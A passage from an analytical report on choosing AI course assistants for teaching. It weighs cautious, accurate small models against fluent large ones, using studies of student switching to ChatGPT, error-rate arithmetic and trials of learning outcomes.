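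Although students were told to use the assigned assistant, 20 of the 132 (15%) also used another chatbot. The share was highest for the version that asked questions and could see the code (7 of 30), but the differences between versions could be due to chance. Seventeen of the 20 said the guidance was inadequate, and a few said the assistant went in circles or forgot the context. Eastwood and colleagues list no complaints about false answers among the reasons. All four versions used the same large model, so a teacher who chooses a larger model can still lose students to other chatbots by making it too reluctant to explain. The 15% figure probably underestimates the share in an ordinary course, because the analysis left out students who never used the assistant.

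*Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes an assistant with a button that turned off its restrictions and showed the model's full answer. Half of the 885 students used the button on at least one of three programming tasks, and 14% used it on all three. Low-performing students used it more often and closer to the deadline. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), six computer science students who used chatbots for quizzes all opposed limits on the answers, and two said they would switch to another model if refused an answer.

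Students may turn to a public chatbot even after a person has helped them. Teaching assistants quoted in *Tutor, Not Solver* said that students frequently paste the advice they are given into ChatGPT instead of thinking about it themselves, though nobody counted how often.

The largest comparison involves a German university's general chatbot, which had no course documents. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen et al., 2025) surveyed 526 students and employees. Of these, 217 regularly used only ChatGPT, 70 used only the campus chatbot, 116 used both and 123 used neither. The researchers recruited partly through the campus chatbot's own page, so its real share of users is probably smaller.

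People who used both the campus chatbot and ChatGPT found them equally useful. They had far fewer privacy concerns about the campus chatbot, trusted it more and noticed fewer hallucinations in it. Yet both ran on GPT-4o by default. On 50 questions about common misconceptions, the campus chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Hannig and colleagues suspect that the university's branding and the lack of a warning in the chat window made users less alert. A university's name may therefore help keep students on its own assistant, but it may also lead them to trust answers that are no more accurate than ChatGPT's.

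### Errors from two tools

If students divide their questions between a course assistant and a public chatbot, the share of wrong answers they get is

w = (1 − s) × w_course + s × w_public,

where s is the share of questions they take to the public chatbot, and w_course and w_public are the shares that each tool answers wrongly.

In a hypothetical example, students in a class have 1,000 questions. With a cautious assistant, they take 400 of them to a public chatbot, and the assistant gets 2% of the rest wrong. With an assistant that gives fuller answers, they take only 100 to the chatbot, and the assistant gets 4% of the rest wrong.

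| Assistant the teacher provides | Wrong answers if the public chatbot errs on 10% | Wrong answers if it errs on 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12 + 40 = 52 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Fuller | 36 + 10 = 46 | 36 + 3 = 39 |

If public chatbots get 10% of questions wrong, the class sees more errors when the teacher provides the cautious assistant, even though that assistant makes half as many errors per question. The cautious assistant would be the better choice if students took fewer than about a third of their questions to public chatbots instead. If public chatbots get 3% wrong, the cautious assistant is better however many questions students take to them.

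The result therefore depends on which questions students take elsewhere. As public chatbots improve, they will draw more students away from the course assistant, but they will also make fewer errors on textbook material, so switching will do less harm on that material. For questions about deadlines and local rules, a better public chatbot is no safer unless it declines to answer or the student gives it the course documents.

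None of these studies counted how many questions went to each tool, so the value of s is unknown. The formula also leaves out students who asked both tools the same question. Some of the astronomy students compared tools this way, and when two answers disagree, a student at least has a reason to check.

### What a course assistant has that ChatGPT lacks

One argument for the cautious assistant is that students will return to it for information a public chatbot lacks, such as this term's deadlines, the rules for late work, and the page of the notes an answer comes from. In South Korea, 39.7% of the questions to the assistant were about the course's projects and 9.7% were about how the course ran, so almost half depended on information specific to the course. The rest were about machine-learning theory and coding practice, which ChatGPT can usually explain without the course documents.

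Student use of an assistant at the Colorado School of Mines gives the reply some support. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) covers 589 users and 12,060 conversations in three computer science courses in spring 2024. The assistant linked to the course materials. For homework it gave hints instead of answers, but 54% of the conversations still used its homework mode. Use stayed high from 6 p.m. to 1 a.m. and peaked before exams. Students asked nothing in about a fifth of the conversations, and some of them may have come only to read the course documents.

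These figures show that many students will use an assistant that withholds solutions, but not how often the same students also used ChatGPT. Several of the researchers also work for the company behind the assistant. Interest can also fade. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) cites another assistant, OwlMentor, whose recorded use fell from 150 events to 71 mid-course, then recovered to 121 before exams. Students also found it less useful as the course went on.

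Students seem to value the connection to their course. In Heissenberger's *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026), programming students saw such a tutor as aligned with the course and aware of their context. In *Bridging LMS and generative AI* (2025), 79% agreed that linking an assistant to course content improved understanding and engagement. Students could like this feature and still prefer ChatGPT, but instructors in the Michigan comparison found the course chatbots helpful far more often than ChatGPT.

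A student can reduce this advantage by giving a public chatbot the syllabus. But that copy won't change when the teacher moves a deadline, whereas staff can update the course assistant's documents for everyone.

Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for questions about the course itself. A correct-only assistant suits these questions because a short stored answer is often enough. A large model that must cite the syllabus could attract students for the same reason. A teacher who offers only the cautious assistant should expect many students to get their explanations from ChatGPT.

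## What students learn with fixed answers and with generative assistants

Premise 4 is that the small model's poorer answers reduce students' learning only a little. No trial found so far compares a small correct-only model with a large fluent one. Each trial below varies one part of that choice. Several use fixed answers, which someone wrote or checked before the student asked. Fixed answers are the purest form of correct-only design because no model rewords them.

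| Trial | One group had | The comparison group had |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia State University | A chatbot with stored answers, plus reminders | The instructor's usual emails |
| Mathematics, adults online | ChatGPT's hints, after filtering | Human tutors' hints, or none |
| Biology, adults online | A chat with a large model about a textbook | A search tool that shows the textbook's own passages |
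| Eedi, UK schools | A conversation with a supervised model | Pre-written hints |
| Schools in Tennessee | An AI tutor beside the exercises | Worked solutions on the same platform |
| High-school mathematics | GPT-4, plain or guarded | No AI |
| Georgia Tech | Jill Watson and ChatGPT | ChatGPT alone |
| University of Maryland | A GPT-4o assistant with course files | The same or similar courses without it |

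### Whether a larger model teaches better

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models of different sizes responded to the same student errors. Larger models generally got higher ratings for teaching quality and came close to the experts on average. Replies that pressed the student for accuracy and reasoning were also rated higher. But these ratings don't measure what students learned from the replies.

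Studies of learning have found less difference between models. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of earlier studies, found no reliable difference in learning outcomes between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, possibly because the tasks rarely needed the newer model's extra abilities. The pooled studies also differed in subject, task and test, so a modest advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. Both models are also much larger than FLAN-T5 base.

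Speed may matter as well. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school, with one of several AI tutors, a human expert or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. In the mathematics sessions, people whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages, which was associated with more correct practice, and more correct practice was associated with larger gains. These are only correlations, but small models usually reply faster, so additional practice may partly make up for their lower quality.

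### Stored answers and filtered hints

*Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot without a generative model in two large online courses at Georgia State University, American government and microeconomics. The university picked courses that many students had failed or dropped. A random half of the students received two or three text messages a week about due dates, missing assignments and where to get help. They could text questions at any hour, and the chatbot replied from a set of answers that teaching staff and administrators had helped write. If it found no suitable answer, it passed the question to a teaching assistant.

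Students with the chatbot were 4 percentage points more likely to earn an A or a B. In microeconomics, women with the chatbot earned final grades 7 points higher than other women, while men gained nothing. Men and women in the comparison group did about equally well, so the difference has no obvious explanation and may partly be chance.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's answers from that of its reminders. Students with the chatbot were more likely to attend the university's tutoring sessions, as we would expect from reminders. Meyer and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which professors' targeted emails, with no chatbot, raised the grades of underrepresented minority students. But the government instructor already emailed targeted reminders to the whole class, and the chatbot had a similar effect there, so the answers may also have helped.

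The benefit did not extend to the students' other courses or to the next semester. This is consistent with the tool helping students keep up with one course's tasks, for which short stored answers are enough. The trial provides little evidence about explanations.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) is the closest test of fixed explanations. The researchers had ChatGPT write worked solutions to mathematics problems and used these as hints. About a third of the solutions were wrong at first, according to KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*. Pardos and Bhandari therefore had ChatGPT solve each problem ten times, grouped the solutions that agreed, and took the most common answer.

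| Subject | Wrong on a single attempt | Wrong after taking the most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

The filter works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If three attempts give x = 4 and the other seven give seven different numbers, the filter picks x = 4. It fails when a model repeats the same mistake, as GPT-4 did with the quartiles in Munich. This is probably why statistics improved least. The method works with a model of any size, but it takes ten times the computation and needs answers that can be compared, so it suits equations better than definitions.

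Pardos and Bhandari removed the remaining wrong solutions before the trial. They randomly assigned 274 adults, recruited online, to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from undergraduate tutors, or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by just under 12% with the tutors' hints, and hardly changed without hints. Only the gain from ChatGPT's hints was significantly larger than the gain without hints, but the gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. About 120 other people started but did not finish, which could have distorted the comparison if one group lost more of its weaker members.

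ChatGPT's hints were also fixed answers by the time learners read them. A filter and the researchers had checked them, and no model changed them afterwards. A teacher can likewise have a large model write hints and check them before a course starts, which provides the model's better writing without the risk of new errors. But these hints cover only the questions someone thought of in advance.

### Reading a text or talking about it

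*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing premise 4. In this online trial, 124 adults who had majored in biology studied meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Everyone watched a 15-minute video and then spent 15 to 25 minutes with one of three tools, all connected to the same textbook.

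The first tool was a search box. GPT-4.1 chose the passages and pictures that best matched the query, and the tool highlighted them in the textbook. Learners therefore read only the book's own text, much as Bailenson and colleagues plan for their course. The second tool was a chatbot, also using GPT-4.1, that explained the material in text with links to the book. The third was the same chatbot with pictures from the book in its replies.

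| Tool | People | Test score, of 10 | Edits to their notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with text and pictures | 42 | 7.24 | 7.1 |
| Search | 41 | 6.77 | 11.4 |
| Chat with text only | 41 | 6.55 | 7.5 |

Learners found the text-only chat easier to use and more engaging than the search tool, but they scored slightly lower with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.7 points in favour of search to 0.2 points in favour of the chat, so the trial rules out a large benefit from the fluent explanations. The only significant difference was between the two chatbots. Taneja and colleagues suggest that learners mistook ease of reading for learning, as ChatGMP's developers had feared. People who used the search tool took more notes, which may have made up for the lack of explanation.

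Seven of the ten test questions involved pictures, which put the text-only chat at a disadvantage. The learners also already knew some biology and took the test straight away. A beginner might learn less from raw textbook passages.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM team and the British mathematics platform Eedi, found that school pupils learned more from live tutoring by chat than from pre-written hints. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, attended five UK schools. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi offered help and then repeated the question. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to the hints and 74 to live tutoring. For each live tutoring session, they also randomly assigned the pupil either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

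The pre-written hints were good examples of fixed answers. Each wrong option on Eedi corresponds to a common misconception, and the hint addressed the misconception behind the pupil's choice. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an account of the misconception and a worked explanation of the right answer, with an instruction not to give that answer away. A tutor read every draft LearnLM wrote and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

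| Help after a mistake | Same question right on the second attempt | First question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second attempt is a weak test of learning, because a pupil who has just discussed a question will often know which option to pick. A pupil who ruled out the first answer and guessed would be right a third of the time. The next unit is a better test. Pupils tutored by supervised LearnLM did 10.1 percentage points better on it than pupils given hints, with a 95% interval from 4.6 to 15.4. They did 5.5 points better than pupils with human tutors, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so that difference may not be real.

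If a pupil cancelled a tutoring session before it began, Eedi showed a hint, and the researchers counted the case under hints. Pupils who cancel may be less patient or less interested than the rest, which could make the hints look worse than they are. The 328 LearnLM sessions in the next-unit comparison came from at most 74 pupils, so the interval is probably too narrow.

Human tutors did nearly as well as LearnLM, so much of the advantage over hints seems to come from having a conversation. A tutor can find out from the pupil's replies what they still misunderstand, which a fixed hint can't do. A small model that only returns stored text lacks this advantage.

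The trial cannot show what happens when a generative assistant's mistakes reach pupils, because tutors checked the model's messages first. Tutors had corrected all five factual errors that the later audit found. In two of them, LearnLM misstated the answer the pupil had chosen. The other three were a wrong highest common factor for 6 and 9, a request for three numbers instead of two, and a Chinese word in an English sentence.

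The audit counted only plain errors of fact. Tutors changed 926 of the 3,617 drafts, and about a third of these changes (roughly 310 drafts, or 8.6% of the total) made the message clearer or more accurate in context. Some of these would probably have counted as errors under the broad definition in the Munich study. The most common reason for a change was pacing, since LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood, and more pupils might have given up without a tutor.

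In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) compared fixed solutions with an AI tutor that had no human supervisor. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Tennessee spent one mathematics lesson on the same platform, with the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, half the pupils saw a worked solution, while the AI tutor led the other half through the problem step by step. The researchers also required some pupils, chosen at random, to get three questions in a row right before moving on. A week later, everyone took a short test.

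During practice, pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Most of this advantage had gone a week later. Where pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first topic they had practised, a marginally significant difference. The AI tutor made almost no difference for pupils who could move on freely.

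The AI tutor's gain of three points is small, but the lesson itself also had a small effect. On the first exercise, pupils who had worked solutions and could move on freely scored only 4.3 points higher on the topic they had practised than on one they had not. The AI tutor may therefore have added a good deal relative to the effect of a short lesson.

The Tennessee result is probably the better guide to how much less pupils learn from a fixed explanation, because it comes from far more pupils and a later test. Its worked solutions were also fuller than Eedi's hints, so pupils without the AI had more to learn from. Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons and exercises, has seen similar results with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. In a two-year school experiment, *One Click Away* found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of scores) over a school year, close to those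 from Khan Academy practice without AI. The typical pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

### Adding a generative assistant to a course

The alternative to a course assistant is more often a course without one, where students have a textbook, a teacher and ChatGPT, than a course with a carefully written hint for every mistake.

Goel reports that in autumn 2023 Georgia Tech randomly divided an online class of more than 600 students into two groups. Both groups could use ChatGPT itself, but only one had access to the ChatGPT version of Jill Watson. About 66% of the students with Jill Watson earned an A, compared with 62% of the others, and about 3% earned a C, compared with 7%.

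If each part had 300 students, the 95% interval for the difference in A grades runs from about 4 points against Jill Watson to 12 points in its favour. The difference in C grades is less likely to be due to chance, but it is based on only about 9 students against 21. Goel calls the differences large enough to be intriguing but small enough for caution. In surveys, students with Jill Watson rated the course's organisation higher, but there was no clear effect on critical thinking or on how well they felt the course taught them. As at Georgia State, the assistant may have helped students manage the course more than understand it.

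A trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 had a much worse result. The provost wanted evidence before offering an assistant to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay (2026) in *Same researcher, opposite results*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues therefore ran the trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students in subjects from English to biology, and reported it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and searched the files each instructor selected.

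The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would offer the assistant. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower where students had access. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Participation, measured by forum replies, assignments and quizzes on the course website, was 0.90 SD lower. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students.

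Across all the courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but the evidence was weaker (p < 0.10). The summary of another version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, omits that figure.

Why is the evidence weak with so many students? The trial assigned instructors, not students, and everyone in a class has the same instructor, exam and grading standard. One strict grader lowers the marks of a whole class. Suppose class averages differ by 0.4 SD from one instructor to the next for such reasons. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 instructors is then at least

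0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.15 SD.

Chance alone would often produce differences of up to about 0.29 SD in either direction, as large as the difference across all courses. Comparing instructors of the same course removes some of this variation but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

A further problem is that hardly anyone used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only its users, the average loss per user would have to be

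0.29 ÷ 0.15 = 1.9 SD,

enough to take an average student into the bottom 3% of the class. For participation, the same sum gives about 6 SD, which is not believable. Bartanen concludes that the main claims are at best unsupported.

Something other than the use of this assistant must therefore explain most of the difference. Having an official assistant may have led students to use other chatbots more freely, or instructors to change how they taught. The instructors who got the assistant may also, by chance, have set fewer quizzes or graded more strictly. The trial is therefore weak evidence that this assistant did harm, though it is still a good reason not to assume that an assistant will help.

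It also does not compare careful tutoring with no tutoring. Instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* describes a Chilean econometrics course in which emails promoting a course assistant before an exam increased its use but not students' performance. As the title indicates, guidance on how to use the assistant did improve learning.

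### Wrong answers, easy answers or less study

A generative assistant could harm learning by giving wrong answers, by giving right answers too readily, or by replacing other study. Only the risk of wrong answers is a reason to choose a model for its accuracy.

The clearest case of harm comes from high-school mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to plain GPT-4, a guarded version that acted as a tutor, or no AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues, whose team includes one of the same researchers, summarise the results. Both versions improved students' work during practice, the guarded version most. On a later exam without AI, students who had used plain GPT-4 did worse than the no-AI group, while students who had used the guarded version did about as well as that group.

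Practice scores rose among students with plain GPT-4, which suggests that false answers were not the main cause of the loss. When Li and colleagues planted errors in a statistics lesson, practice scores fell. Students with plain GPT-4 evidently got enough right answers to do well in practice, but didn't do the work of finding those answers themselves. GPT-4 did make mistakes in mathematics, so errors may have added to the loss, but an assistant that handed out only correct solutions could have done much the same harm.

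The guarded version avoided the harm, but its students learned no more than those without AI, which is an awkward result for supporters of large models. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some students may have lost interest once they realised the assistant would not give them the answers.

Easy access to an AI tutor does not always hurt learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an exam and were rewarded for good results. Some had only a textbook, while others also had an AI tutor, either from the start or only after reading on their own. Students with the AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook, and those who had it from the start did best. This is evidence against premise 4, since the textbook was a fixed and reliable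 source and students learned more when they could also ask questions about it.

The results may differ from those of the high-school trial because the students had different tasks. Students reading a chapter have no exercises for the AI to solve, so its explanations add to the reading, whereas students with homework problems can have the AI do the work they were supposed to learn from. If this is right, an assistant can explain the textbook freely but should limit its help on assignments, whatever the size of its model.

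The evidence on whether assistants displace other study is mixed. Maryland's figures suggest that they do, but have the problems described above. In the biology trial, people with a chatbot took fewer notes than people with a search tool. Fischer and colleagues found that reading did not suffer, as their paper's title states.

Accuracy is the hardest of the three to judge, because several of the best results come from assistants whose makers had largely dealt with errors beforehand. On Eedi, the model had a worked explanation and a tutor checked each message. Pardos and Bhandari filtered out the wrong hints. In a physics trial at Harvard, students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class. That tutor had the correct solutions in advance and released them a step at a time, according to Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*. These results support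 making an assistant accurate, but the teams did so with prepared material or checks rather than by relying on a small model.

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of research on AI tutors. They find that the tutors can improve learning, depending on the teaching structure, how far students engage and how researchers measure learning. They also find little evidence on whether students remember the material later or can apply it to something new. A fluent assistant could therefore help students more or less over a whole degree than a same-day test suggests.

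### What a missing answer costs

The hypothetical 100 questions from the first section can show what premise 4 is worth. There, a missing answer counted as 0. Suppose instead that a student who gets no answer reads the notes and learns a share v of what a good answer would have taught. The large model (90 right, 8 wrong, 2 missing) is then worth 90 + 2v − 8L and the small one (60 right, 2 wrong, 38 missing) 60 + 38v − 2L, so the small model is the better choice when

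L > 5 − 6v.

If v is 0, the limit is 5, as before. It falls to 2 if v is 0.5, and to 0.8 if v is 0.7. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that v is high.

The trials suggest that v can be high when students have a good text on the exact point where they are stuck. In the biology trial, students learned at least about as much from textbook passages as from a text-only chat. In Tennessee, worked solutions came within a few points of an AI tutor. In Pardos and Bhandari's trial, human tutors' hints produced about 0.7 times the gain of ChatGPT's hints, although that ratio is imprecise. But people who had no hints hardly improved, which puts v near 0 for students who get nothing in place of an answer.

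These trials also give fixed text an advantage it would not have in most courses. Eedi matched its text to the wrong option the pupil had picked, and the Tennessee platform matched its text to the exercise on the screen, so the text always fitted the problem. A course assistant has only the student's wording to work from. When it returns an irrelevant reply, as ChatGMP sometimes did, v is close to 0, or negative if the reply misleads the student.

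A teacher who prefers a cautious assistant can raise v without changing the model. If the assistant declines to explain eigenvalues but opens the right page of the notes, the student still has something to learn from.
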